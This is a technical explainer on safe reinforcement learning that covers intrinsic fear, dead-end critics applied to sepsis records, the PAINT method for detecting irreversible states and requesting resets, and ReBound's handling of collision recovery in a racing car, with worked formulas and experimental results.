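Lipton and colleagues propose a method called intrinsic fear, which needs a programmer who can recognize a catastrophe after it has happened. Whenever one occurs, the program copies the last few states before it into a "danger" buffer, and the number of states copied is called the fear radius. Other states go into a "safe" buffer. A second network, the fear model F, learns to distinguish danger states from safe ones, with half of its training examples drawn from each buffer. Catastrophes are rare enough for the program to keep every danger state, so the fear model keeps training on these states long after the agent has stopped visiting them.

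The output of the fear model lies between 0 and 1 and lowers the critic's target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here the maximum is over the actions available in s′, and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. (The paper's version of this formula leaves out γ.) If the step ends in a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. If this one-time penalty were the only one, the critic would forget it. But the term λF(s′) also applies to the steps before a catastrophe, so an agent that starts to drift back towards one gets lower targets as soon as it comes near, before another catastrophe occurs.

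Sampling equally from the two buffers distorts F, which Lipton and colleagues describe as a probability. Suppose 1% of the states an agent visits belong in the danger buffer. A state with this average risk of 1% appears equally often in the training examples from each buffer, so the fear model outputs 0.5 for it. The output ranks states by danger but doesn't give the frequency of catastrophes.

In Adventure Seeker, the fear radius was five steps and the fear factor was 40, against a reward of at most 1 per step. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 episodes. In Cart-Pole, with a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves before a failure, so the penalty fell on states from which the pole could no longer be saved. A radius of 20 steps included states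 from which the agent could still recover, and with it the method far outperformed the ordinary DQN.

Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, training the DQN more often on catastrophes. It performed no better than the ordinary DQN, which suggests that the warning zone matters as well as the memory.

For three Atari games, they counted each lost life as a catastrophe and used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. Intrinsic fear increased the score in all three:

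- In Asteroids, the agent also lost fewer lives.
- In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly.
- In Seaquest, a diving game, the agent scored more but lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it had found a strategy that trades lives for points.

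The Seaquest result shows that in any method that subtracts fear from reward, a large enough reward can still outweigh the fear, even though separate networks estimate the two.

Fear can also make the agent too cautious. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, a perfect fear model reduces the average reward per step by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 2%, the loss is at most 0.01. With λ = 40, as in Adventure Seeker, the same ε allows a loss of 0.8, so the guarantee is weak. In practice the agent may lose far less by staying a little lower on the hill. The bound is useful only where the best policy keeps well away from danger, which may not be the case in car racing, where the best line can run close to the wall.

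### Dead-ends

The fear radius is a guess at how long before a catastrophe the decisive mistake occurs. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) removed the need for this guess. They studied environments in which an agent can spend an unknown time in dead-ends before the episode ends. Dead-ends are especially harmful to learning when the reward is far from the start, a combination they call the bridge effect.

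The patent application *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020) illustrates the method with a game in which the agent must cross a narrow bridge. Any step off the side starts a fall of random length, and the agent gets no signal that the fall has begun. A randomly exploring agent almost never reaches the far side. If half of all moves were fatal, it would survive ten moves about once in 1,000 attempts and 25 moves about once in 34 million. Until the agent has crossed at least once, a critic that learns only from the reward for crossing has no basis for valuing the bridge above the fall.

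Scores for a single step can't identify a dead-end. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, proves this with two actions that have the same probability under the model, the same immediate reward and the same immediate safety cost. Only one of them leaves a way to finish the task safely, but a rule that uses only these scores can't distinguish them. The paper's ideal rule also uses the probability of a safe and successful continuation, and excludes an action if this is zero. That probability is defined for the robot's current policy, so a state can be a dead-end for one robot but not for a more skilled one.

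### A value that equals minus a probability

The second critic in the dead-end method has a discount factor of 1 and its own reward, which is −1 for a step into a bad terminal state and 0 for every other step. An episode that ends badly therefore has a return of −1, however long it lasts, and any other episode has a return of 0. The value of a state is minus the probability that an episode from that state ends badly. If 30% of those episodes end badly, the value is −0.3.

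The critic's values are based on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on. The Q-value Q_D(s, a) is therefore minus the lowest achievable probability of a bad ending after action a. In a dead-end this probability is 1, so every action has a value of −1. The usual value of zero after termination is correct here because the step into the bad ending has already supplied the −1.

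Suppose an operator can run a worn machine at high speed for an hour. There is a 10% chance that it breaks down at once and a 20% chance that a bearing cracks, which makes a later breakdown certain. Otherwise it survives the hour undamaged, and the safest way of finishing the job then carries a 10% risk of a breakdown. Working backwards, the values one step later are:

- −1 for a cracked bearing
- −0.1 for an undamaged machine

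A breakdown during the hour gives the reward of −1 directly. The value of running at high speed is

0.1 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.7 × (−0.1) = −0.37

so the risk of a breakdown is at least 37%. It makes no difference whether the cracked bearing fails after ten steps or 500.

Discounting would invalidate this interpretation. At γ = 0.99, a dead-end 500 steps before its bad ending is worth about −0.0066, which is higher than the −0.01 for an immediate risk of 1%. Without discounting, the dead-end is worth −1 and the immediate risk is still worth −0.01, which removes the preference for distant catastrophes described in the previous section.

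*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) keeps the discount and adjusts the threshold for raising an alarm instead. It counts failure as a cost of 1, so a dead-end at most H steps from failure has a value of at least γ^(H−1), while a safe state has a value of 0. Setting the threshold therefore requires knowing the longest possible delay before failure. The paper also argues that the critic should estimate risk assuming the safest future actions, because a critic that assumes the agent's current policy can mistake a safe state for a dead-end when the agent hasn't yet learned what to do there. Intrinsic fear has the same weakness, because its danger buffer records what happened to the agent even if the agent could have avoided it.

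An agent that never ends an episode also has a value of 0, so the risk critic can't guide it toward completing the task, and a second critic still has to learn the task reward. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) takes a stricter approach for planning problems, where the possible results of each action are known. A state has a value of 0 if some policy is guaranteed to avoid failure and 1 if none is, so a state with an unavoidable 1% risk of failure has the same value as one where failure is certain.

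### Limiting how often the agent takes a risk

The method uses the risk estimate to limit the probability π(s, a) with which a policy chooses an action:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

The operator in the example may run the machine at high speed at most 63% of the time. An action that certainly leads to a dead-end has a limit of 0%. With the discounted value of −0.0066, that action's limit would be 99.3%, so the rule would hardly restrict it.

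The rule works with any method of exploration. In the simplest version, the secure random walk, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to 1 + Q_D. All estimates start at 0, so the agent begins by choosing at random and learns to avoid dead-ends by entering them. Ordinary exploration could take millions of episodes on bridges of length 11 to 15. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri report that an agent using the secure random walk learned to cross a bridge of length 25 in fewer than 3,000 episodes. The separate estimate speeds up learning here because the agent spends less time falling.

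The rule is much weaker than a ban. If one action leads to a dead-end half the time and another never does, the rule lets the agent choose the risky action half the time, which gives a 25% chance of entering a dead-end on a single step. This may be acceptable in a simulator, where the agent has to try uncertain actions to learn about them, but not on a real machine.

Sometimes no policy can satisfy the rule. If there are only two actions and each carries a 60% risk of entering a dead-end, the rule limits each action's probability to 40%, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. The secure random walk then chooses each action half the time and exceeds both limits, although the patent application presents the rule as guaranteed.

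### Dead-ends in intensive care records

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) applied the same critic to patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A program can't experiment on patients, and learning the best treatment from old records alone is unreliable, but the researchers argue that the records may still be enough to identify treatments to avoid.

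The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients in intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Fatemi and colleagues used the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. Each record covered up to 72 hours in four-hour steps. At each step, the program received 44 measurements, such as blood pressure and heart rate, and the treatment given. The 25 possible treatments combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

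One network summarized each patient's history as a state. A second, the D-network, used a reward of −1 for death to estimate Q_D. A third, the R-network, used a reward of +1 for recovery to estimate the highest achievable probability of recovery. If every patient either dies or recovers, perfect estimates from the D- and R-networks would contain the same information, so the R-network serves as a check on errors in the D-network.

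Deaths are rare in the data, so each training batch of 64 steps included two extra steps chosen from the last steps of patients who died. Like the danger buffer in intrinsic fear, this keeps the bad endings in training. It also makes death more common in the training batches than in the data, so the outputs are no longer exact probabilities.

A treatment was red-flagged if its D-network value was −0.25 or lower and its R-network value was 0.75 or lower. A patient's state was red-flagged if the median values of the 25 treatments met the same thresholds. In theory, a state is a dead-end only if even the best treatment has a value of −1, but the median was used because the highest of 25 estimates is likely to be an error. A red flag on a state therefore means that a typical treatment appears to carry a risk of death of at least about 25%, which is far from showing that death is unavoidable.

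The table gives the share of test patients with a red flag, among those whose records were long enough.

| Hours before the end of the record | State flagged, patients who died | State flagged, survivors | Treatment flagged, patients who died | Treatment flagged, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
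| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

The method rarely raised false alarms, but it also gave few warnings. Four hours before the end, 78% of the patients who died had no red flag on their state, and only 5% of them had a red flag throughout their last 24 hours. These figures may also overstate the method's accuracy, because Fatemi and colleagues chose the thresholds from histograms of the test patients' values.

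The researchers looked more closely at 151 patients whose first flag came neither too early nor too late in their stay. Before the flag, the 74 who died and the 77 who survived had similar estimated values and similar scores on a standard organ-failure scale. Afterwards the two groups diverged. The estimated values had begun to fall four to eight hours before the flag, which might give doctors time to react.

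In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) tried to give earlier warnings, using 6,188 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database. Their networks estimate the whole range of possible returns, not just the average, and flag patients by the average of the worst part of that range. They also trained the networks to give cautious values to treatments that the data don't contain. The new method flagged patients about ten hours earlier on average. The score for separating patients who died from survivors rose from 0.66 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

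Averaging only the worst tenth of outcomes changes what the value means. A patient's return is either −1 or 0, so at a 5% risk of death, half of the worst tenth are deaths and the average is −0.5. At any risk of 10% or more, the average is −1. With perfect estimates, the new value would rank patients no better than the probability of death does, so the improvement must come from more accurate learning. The cautious training alone raised the old method's score to 0.77. Some of the extra warning time also comes from a lower alarm threshold, since survivors were flagged earlier too.

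### What records of past treatment cannot show

Fatemi and colleagues conclude that 12% of the treatments given to dying patients reduced their chances of survival. That figure is the share of treatments with a red flag 24 hours before death. It doesn't show that the treatments did harm, because doctors choose treatments according to how ill a patient looks, and some of what they see isn't in the 44 measurements.

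Suppose half the patients with the same recorded state are severe cases, of whom 40% die, and half are mild cases, of whom 10% die, whatever the treatment. Doctors recognize the severe cases at the bedside and give a high dose to 80% of them, but to only 20% of the mild ones. The death rate is then 34% with the high dose and 16% with the low dose. A critic trained on these records would flag the high dose as dangerous, even though it is harmless. Killian and colleagues say they make no causal claims about treatments, and the 2021 paper leaves the question to future work.

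The definition of a dead-end also refers to every possible treatment, while the records contain only the treatments that doctors gave. Even if everyone in a certain state died, an untried treatment might have saved them. The D-network estimates the value of an untried treatment by extrapolating from other cases, and the median reduces the effect of extrapolation errors without removing them. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) addresses this gap in a sepsis benchmark derived from MIMIC-III by reporting intervals for actions that the data don't support.

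How a patient's record ended is uncertain. A patient counts as having died only if death came within 48 hours of the final observation, a definition that *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses. Someone who died three days later therefore counts as a survivor, and the learning rule treats a truncated record as one that ended in recovery.

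For patients who died, the last recorded point may come hours or days before biological death, for instance when doctors disconnect life support or a patient asks for treatment to stop. If doctors withdraw treatment from everyone in a certain condition because they believe it is hopeless, all of those patients die, and no one can tell from the records whether the doctors were right. Fatemi and colleagues warn that nobody should use the flags on their own to deny a patient treatment. If a hospital did so, the resulting deaths would be recorded and would look like further evidence that the flagged states were dead-ends.

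## Irreversible states that do not end the episode

The dead-end method depends on the episode eventually reaching a bad ending, which gives the reward of −1, but some permanent damage never ends the episode. If a robot arm pushes a mug out of its own reach, the arm still works and the program keeps running, but the robot can't complete its task until a person puts the mug back. The problem is most serious in training with few resets, which spares people from restoring the scene every few hundred steps. *When to Ask for Help*, by Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, proposes a method for this setting called PAINT (proactive agent interventions). The agent learns to recognize irreversible states, assigns them a fixed low value, and asks a person for a reset when it is in one.

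### What an ordinary critic learns from a stuck robot

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 on each step that a mug stands on its target and 0 otherwise. After an accident leaves the mug out of reach, every reward is 0. But nearly every reward before the accident was also 0, because the mug wasn't on its target then either. The two situations differ only in what the robot can still achieve, which neither the reward nor the termination flag shows.

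In the stuck state, the critic's target is 0 + γV, where V is its own estimate for the same state. As with the idle wrecked machine earlier, each full update at γ = 0.99 removes only 1% of an estimate that starts too high. Early in training, before the robot has ever succeeded, the critic instead values every state at about 0, so losing the mug appears to make no difference to the return.

The stuck state also fills the training data. One of PAINT's test tasks has a scheduled reset only every 200,000 steps. If the robot loses the mug after 10,000 steps, 95% of the data collected by the next reset comes from states where no action makes any difference. Plaut and colleagues note that some theoretical guarantees would count this robot as successful. Those guarantees compare the agent with the best policy from its current state, and every policy is optimal when all actions are equally bad.

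A long run of low rewards doesn't prove that a state is irreversible. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand up from lying down, without resets. The robot could always get up, but with one algorithm its torso stayed in almost the same low position for a long time because the agent explored too little. With another algorithm, SAC, occasional random resets roughly tripled the agent's gain in reward over a random policy.

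### Finding the moment when the robot got stuck

In PAINT, a person labels states as reversible or irreversible. A state is reversible if some sequence of actions could take the agent back to where it starts, and irreversible if only an outside reset can do that. The label depends on the environment, not on the agent's current skill. Xie and colleagues assume that the best policy passes only through reversible states. An egg-cracking task would violate this assumption because a cracked egg can't be restored, so the robot's successes would get the same label as damage.

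Labeling every state would take far too long, but the person only has to find where the irreversible states begin. An agent that gets stuck stays stuck until the reset, so the record between two resets is a reversible stretch, sometimes followed by an irreversible one. The person can find the boundary by binary search, judging the middle state first, then the middle of whichever half contains the boundary, and so on. This takes about 18 judgments for a record of 200,000 steps. The person makes them while resetting the environment, so the labels require no extra visit.

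The reversibility classifier, a small neural network, trains on all the labeled states. It outputs a value R(s) between 0 (irreversible) and 1 (reversible). The classifier is needed because labels arrive only with a reset, while the critic trains continuously.

### A fixed value for every stuck state

PAINT replaces the reward for any step that leads to an irreversible state with R_min − ε, where R_min is the lowest reward the environment can give and ε is a margin. The agent can't leave, so it receives the same reward on every later step, and the value of being stuck is

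(R_min − ε)/(1 − γ)

Since this value is known in advance, the critic doesn't have to learn it by bootstrapping. Its target becomes

R(s′)[r + γQ(s′, a′)] + (1 − R(s′))(R_min − ε)/(1 − γ)

If the next state has a label, the label replaces the classifier's output, R(s′). The target is then either the ordinary one or the fixed value, which doesn't contain the critic's own estimate. For recent states without labels, the classifier's output mixes the two targets. In a task with a mug on a table, the agent succeeded almost 100% of the time, but only about 60% of the time when Xie and colleagues treated all unlabeled states as reversible.

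The penalty has the same form as in SMBPO, with C = ε − R_min, but it can be much smaller. PAINT labels the first irreversible state, so the delay H is 0 and C only has to be greater than −R_min, which means ε > 0. Xie and colleagues prove that if actions have fixed results, any action that keeps the agent in reversible states has a Q-value at least ε higher than any action that doesn't, under any policy.

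The guarantee is much weaker when an action's outcome is random. For example, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, one action might leave the agent in a reversible state with probability 99%, while a trap does so with probability 0.1%. The margin ε must then exceed 0.11 for the first action to have the higher value under every policy. If the trap's probability is 0.5%, ε must exceed 1.02, and at 1% no margin is large enough.

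In the experiments, ε was 0 in two tasks and apparently 0.1 in the other two. The paper gives −0.1, but under its own formula that would make getting stuck worth +10 at γ = 0.99. A positive ε helps most before the robot's first success, when all other states are still worth 0. With ε = 0.1, a stuck state is worth −10 as soon as it is labeled, whereas with ε = 0 it is also worth 0 until the first success.

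### Asking for a reset

The agent requests a reset when R(s) falls below 0.5. Before the reset, it takes random actions for a few hundred steps to collect more examples of irreversible states. These random actions made learning in a maze significantly more efficient. Among thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, 0.5 worked well in every task that had no regular resets, while high thresholds such as 0.9 sometimes did worse.

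Other rules for requesting a reset need no labels, but they measure something other than irreversibility. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second policy to return to the start and requested a reset after N failed attempts. A larger N means fewer resets but more time spent stuck, and an attempt may fail only because the second policy is still unskilled. Wan and colleagues let the agent choose a reset as one of its ordinary actions. This worked at least as well as built-in resets on some simulated robots, but every algorithm did considerably worse on the humanoid, which has far more possible states.

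An agent can ask for help whenever its value estimate is low, since a stuck robot can't earn much reward. When Xie and colleagues tried this rule in the mug task, the agent asked about half as often but ended with a significantly lower success rate. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) suggest in *UniIntervene* that such a rule is unreliable because a robot often passes through low-value states in normal work, for example while aligning a part or adjusting its grip. Their method instead checks whether the estimate has stopped rising over recent steps, and if so, a learned policy tries to steer the arm back to a better state. Across five tasks on a real robot, the average success rate was 88%, compared with 81% for an existing method, and the share of steps under human control was 14.6% instead of 34.3%. Some cases still need a person, because a stalled estimate doesn't distinguish a lost object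 from a clumsy attempt.

### Interventions and labels in four tasks

Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Irreversible state | Scheduled resets | Resets used | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | In a trench | Every 500 steps | About 400, all scheduled | 3,260 |
| Tabletop | Mug dropped beyond a boundary | Every 200,000 steps | 80 | 1,021 |
| Peg insertion | Peg off the table | Every 100,000 steps | 124 | 2,083 |
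| Half-Cheetah | Robot on its back | None | About 750 | 8,748 |

In the tabletop and peg tasks, one policy attempted the task and another moved the robot and object back towards states from demonstrations, so that the robot could keep practising without a reset. PAINT needed about one reset per 25,000 steps, and it requested them less often as training went on. Ordinary episodic training reset the tabletop task every 2,000 steps and the peg task every 1,000. Eysenbach and colleagues' method also needed far more resets than PAINT. A method with the same pair of policies but no rule for requesting resets used only ten and made no meaningful progress.

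On Half-Cheetah, PAINT was compared with a version of SMBPO that received a correct label at every step and a reset as soon as the robot flipped over. PAINT needed about as many resets to reach its final performance, but used 8,748 labels instead of 3 million. In the maze, PAINT used 3,260 labels, while two safe-learning methods needed 200,000. A variant of PAINT that requested a label only when the classifier's prediction was uncertain needed fewer than 100 and succeeded about as often.

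However, the tabletop agent also received 100 demonstrations and 1,000 examples of irreversible states before training began, nearly as many examples as the labels it later requested.

### When the classifier is wrong

PAINT uses the same classifier to lower values and to decide when to ask for help, so one mistake can disable both. If the classifier outputs a value close to 1 when the mug is lost, the critic bootstraps from the stuck state again and the agent doesn't ask for help. New labels would correct the classifier, but they come only with the next reset, which may be 200,000 steps away in the tabletop task and may never happen on Half-Cheetah. Xie and colleagues warn that such mistakes are likely where irreversible states first appear late in training.

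Classifying a reversible state as irreversible causes an unnecessary reset and lowers the value of a harmless state, but it can also be useful. In the maze, the final classifier correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible and everything else as irreversible, including open areas that the agent could easily have left. The agent didn't need those areas, so avoiding them reduced unnecessary exploration.

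Xie and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. If R(s) is never wrong by more than δ, the loss in value is at most

2δ(R_max − R_min + ε)/(1 − γ)²

For rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 22,000δ. All values lie between −10 and 100, so the bound is uninformative unless the classifier is within 0.5% of the truth everywhere. The maze classifier was far less accurate than that, and the agent still learned the task. Classifier mistakes matter much less in states that the agent has no reason to visit.

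A single wrong answer in the binary search mislabels a whole stretch of the record, so even a few wrong labels can do a lot of damage. To test this, Xie and colleagues gave states in the maze's trenches the wrong label 20% of the time. They also made the search more robust by using the majority label among ten neighboring states. The agent succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 80% when the errors instead affected reversible states near the trenches.

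### Who repairs the damage

Marking a stuck state as terminal would also replace the bootstrapped target with a fixed number, but that number would be the last reward, whereas PAINT ignores the last reward and uses (R_min − ε)/(1 − γ). The two targets are identical if R_min, ε and the last reward are all 0, as in the maze. They differ sharply if the robot loses 1 on every step until it finishes, because termination would end the losses and so make losing the mug attractive. Under PAINT with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, losing the mug is worth −110, which is worse than the −100 for working forever without success.

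In the machine example, suppose a wrecked machine stands idle and earns 0. Under termination, wrecking the machine is worth 10, the payment for scrap. Under PAINT with ε = 0.1, it is worth −10, because the payment for scrap no longer counts. Both values are calculated as if nobody will ever repair the machine, although in training somebody does, and with PAINT the agent asks for the repair. Neither return includes the cost of the repair work, so a designer who wants fewer requests has to raise ε.

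Another option is to let the return continue across the reset and subtract a penalty for the repair. Without a penalty, wrecking the machine was worth 109 and keeping it was worth 100, so keeping it is better only if the penalty exceeds 9. Wan and colleagues trained walking robots with this method, using a penalty of 10 for each reset after a fall. A humanoid trained with SAC needed 164 resets in 10,000 steps, compared with 1.4 after ordinary episodic training, and earned more reward per step because it moved more aggressively. In a separate comparison, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 reduced the resets from 215 to 2, with almost no loss of reward from walking. The right penalty depends on the cost of a repair, so no penalty is right for damage that nobody can repair.

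### Detecting irreversibility in more recent work

In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Their simulated arm received a new pick-and-place instruction every 80 steps. One model, SpatialVLA, learned to succeed 65% of the time when the simulation was reset before each instruction, but only 2% of the time when it was reset every 2,560 steps. Returning the arm to its usual pose between tasks raised the 2% to 14%. The remaining problem was that objects drifted out of reach, after which the robot received no reward.

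Wu and colleagues then added a script that checked for lost objects between tasks and reset the scene if it found any. Success rose to 64%. The script added no penalty for losing an object, which suggests that much of the harm had come from useless data and not from wrong values for the stuck states. The script was also the best method when resets were limited to 1,000. Training the robot to put objects back itself didn't help, because this was as hard to learn as the original tasks and the robot could lose objects while practising. The script reads object positions from the simulator, so a real robot would need a detector that uses camera images.

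A simulator can also produce labels without a person. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) restored saved states from 51 failed runs and let the robot continue four times from each. It placed the point of no return at the earliest tested state from which all four continuations failed, as long as they also failed from every later tested state. This took 3,509 continuations. Four attempts can miss a recoverable state, since a robot with a 30% chance of success fails all four 24% of the time. The test also measures whether the current policy can recover, whereas PAINT's labels concern whether any policy could.

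An agent can estimate reversibility from its own experience by learning which of two states usually comes first. In a comparison by Xie and colleagues, a method of this kind needed many more resets than PAINT. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combines this kind of estimate with a rollback, which returns the agent to an earlier state after a bad move. In two small benchmark environments, the combination reduced catastrophic failures by over 99%. Most of the benefit came from the rollback, and the estimate alone was harmful. A rollback is a kind of reset, and a physical robot cannot use one to undo damage such as a broken glass.

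The alternative is to prevent such damage. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a robot's next few actions would break something or push an object out of bounds. If the predicted risk is too high, a separate recovery policy takes over. This reduced failures by 73.1% on a real robot and episodes with failures by 43.6% in simulation. Between 879 and 3,393 such episodes still occurred per million simulated steps, depending on the task. The model first had to learn from recorded failures. For the real robot, people caused these failures on purpose, steering the arm by remote control.

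Better skills also reduce the number of situations that require a person. The system in *Recova* (2026) practises recoveries in a simulated copy of the workspace and asks for a human demonstration only when it has no suitable recovery. Over four rounds of data collection on one task, the rate of human intervention fell from 87.5% to 0%. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) avoids most resets by choosing each new task to suit the scene the last one left. In a six-hour run on a real robot, people still had to restore the scene 30 times, about once every 12 minutes.

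## Collisions and emergency stops that do not end the task

When a robot loses its mug, the program keeps running, and an ordinary critic's value estimates may not reflect the loss. Programmers can make the opposite mistake by marking a collision as a termination when the robot can back away from the wall and carry on. The critic then assigns zero value to everything after the collision.

*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) studied this mistake with a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car learned to drive on indoor tracks with slippery floors and walls of flexible hose. It chose a speed and a steering angle 20 times a second, using a laser scanner and motion sensors but no map. It practised alone except when people placed it on the track or changed its batteries. When it hit a wall, a fixed controller took over and drove it clear at no more than 1 m/s. After 30 steps without contact,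 the learned policy took control again. This recovery is not a reset, because the car continues from where it crashed and loses time.

Racing requires accurate value estimates for states close to a crash, because the fastest line runs near the walls and the best speed for a corner is just below the speed at which the car crashes.

### Three values for the same crash

The reward at each step is the car's speed, in units of 10 m/s. A collision subtracts ten times the speed just before impact. The smaller track has a speed limit of 3 m/s, so a car that always drives at the limit earns 0.3 per step, for a discounted return of 30 at γ = 0.99. If it hits a wall at that speed and stops, the reward for that step is −3.

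The possible targets for this step all have the form

r + γ^L V(s_rec)

where s_rec is the state in which the learned policy takes over again, and L is the number of steps the rule counts until then. On one simulated course, recovery took 38 steps on average, or just under two seconds. The true L is then 39, because the action that caused the crash also takes a step. If the car is soon back at full speed, V(s_rec) is about 30, and the targets are:

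- **Termination:** −3. The rule drops the second term, as if recovery took for ever.
- **Time-out:** −3 + 0.99 × 30 = 26.7. The rule sets L to 1, as if the car recovered instantly.
- **ReBound:** −3 + 0.99³⁹ × 30 = 17.3. The rule uses the true L.

Driving on without a crash is worth 30, so the crash appears to reduce the value by 33 under termination, 3.3 under the time-out rule and 12.7 under ReBound. A 38-step recovery leaves 0.99³⁸, or 68%, of the value the car would have had after recovering instantly, while termination leaves none of it.

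The choice of target can change which policy looks best. Suppose a slow policy drives at 2 m/s and never crashes, which gives it a value of 20, while a fast policy drives at 3 m/s with a 1% chance of a full-speed crash at every step. The fast policy has a value of 13.4 under termination, 26.7 under the time-out rule and 20.3 under ReBound. Over a long run, counting the time lost in recovery, it averages a reward of about 0.19 per step, compared with 0.20 for the slow policy. The two are therefore almost equally good, but termination strongly favors the slow policy and the time-out rule the fast one.

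Honda and colleagues took the time-out rule from *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), in which an agent alternates between a policy that performs a task and one that returns the robot to its starting area. The agent switches when it reaches its current goal or runs out of time, and sometimes when it is confident of reaching the goal anyway. If a switch counted as a termination, a state's value under one policy would depend on how often the agent switched there, and therefore on the other policy's behavior. Bootstrapping at the switch keeps the targets consistent. A switch causes no delay to penalize, because the first policy could have continued from the same state, whereas a crashed car must recover before it can continue.

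In the racing experiments, both the time-out rule and ReBound bootstrap from the recovered state. Bootstrapping from the crashed state, where the learned policy never acts, would bring back the problem of edge-of-reach states.

### The hidden collision penalty

Honda and colleagues compare the termination target with the return that the car collects when it drives on. Let τ_c be the number of steps up to and including the crash, and τ_r the number of recovery steps, which have a reward of zero. Then

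full return = return up to the crash + γ^(τ_c + τ_r) × return after recovery

Termination keeps only the first part. On average, the missing part is

γ^(τ_c + τ_r) V(s_rec)

Honda and colleagues call this the hidden collision penalty, because it makes a crash look worse but doesn't appear in the reward function. In the example, the hidden penalty is 0.99³⁹ × 30 = 20.3, nearly seven times the explicit penalty of 3.

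The hidden penalty grows as recovery gets faster. A quick recovery costs the car little, but termination removes the same later value however long recovery takes. For a crash on the current step and a later value of 30, that value is 0.99 × 30 = 29.7, which divides as follows:

| Recovery steps | Value really lost through the delay | Hidden penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29.7 |
| 38 | 9.4 | 20.3 |
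| 100 | 18.8 | 10.9 |
| 640 | 29.7 | 0.05 |

The hidden penalty also changes during training, even though the reward stays the same. Early on, when the car's later driving is worth only 5, the penalty is 3.4, and it rises as the car gets faster.

Honda and colleagues gave the recovery steps zero reward because backing away from a wall has a negative speed, for which the learned policy isn't responsible. With zero reward during recovery, losing time lowers the return only if driving usually earns positive reward. If every step of driving earned −1, driving for ever would be worth −100 at a discount factor of 0.99. A crash with no explicit penalty, followed by 38 zero-reward recovery steps, would be worth −1 − 0.99³⁹ × 100 = −68.6, so the agent would gain about 31 by crashing.

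### Results on simulated courses

Honda and colleagues added each target to TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans ahead with a learned model and uses a critic to estimate the return after the plan ends. Here it planned three steps ahead. They trained each version five times on each of three simulated courses and tested the final policies from ten starting positions. A test run ended after 500 steps or at the first collision. They also tested a planning controller that does not learn. The table gives the average return, with the share of runs that ended in a collision in brackets.

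| Method | LabTrack-Sim | MoscowRaceway | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning controller | 7.6 (0%) | 64.9 (100%) | 144.4 (83%) |
| Termination | 52.9 (70%) | 136.3 (87%) | 161.9 (73%) |
| Time-out | 11.1 (100%) | 84.5 (100%) | 52.7 (100%) |
| ReBound | 139.7 (3%) | 234.8 (30%) | 220.7 (33%) |
| True recovery time only | 47.4 (50%) | 130.6 (97%) | 83.9 (93%) |
| Reward centering only | 18.2 (23%) | 110.7 (73%) | 118.9 (63%) |

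A car that drove at the speed limit for all 500 steps of LabTrack-Sim would score 150, so ReBound came close to the maximum there. The planning controller had no collisions on that course because it stopped in front of walls.

The cars trained with the time-out rule crashed in every test run, which fits a rule that assigns no penalty to recovery. The cars trained with termination crashed in 70% to 87% of their runs, although the hidden penalty for crashing should have made them too careful. ReBound scored higher than termination even though the test ignored everything after the first collision, as the termination target assumes. ReBound also crashed less during training, when the recovery controller was active for 10–22% of the driving time, compared with 22–39% for termination. The hidden penalty therefore can't fully explain termination's results, and the critics' errors near a crash, described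 below, appear to matter more.

### Subtracting the average reward

The last two rows of the table separate the two parts of ReBound. The version that only counts the true recovery time scored higher than the time-out rule but lower than termination on all three courses, and its return on LabTrack-Sim rose during training and then fell. ReBound also needed reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward.

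Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, explain why this helps in a task that never ends. The value of a state is approximately the sum of two parts:

average reward/(1 − γ) + relative value of the state

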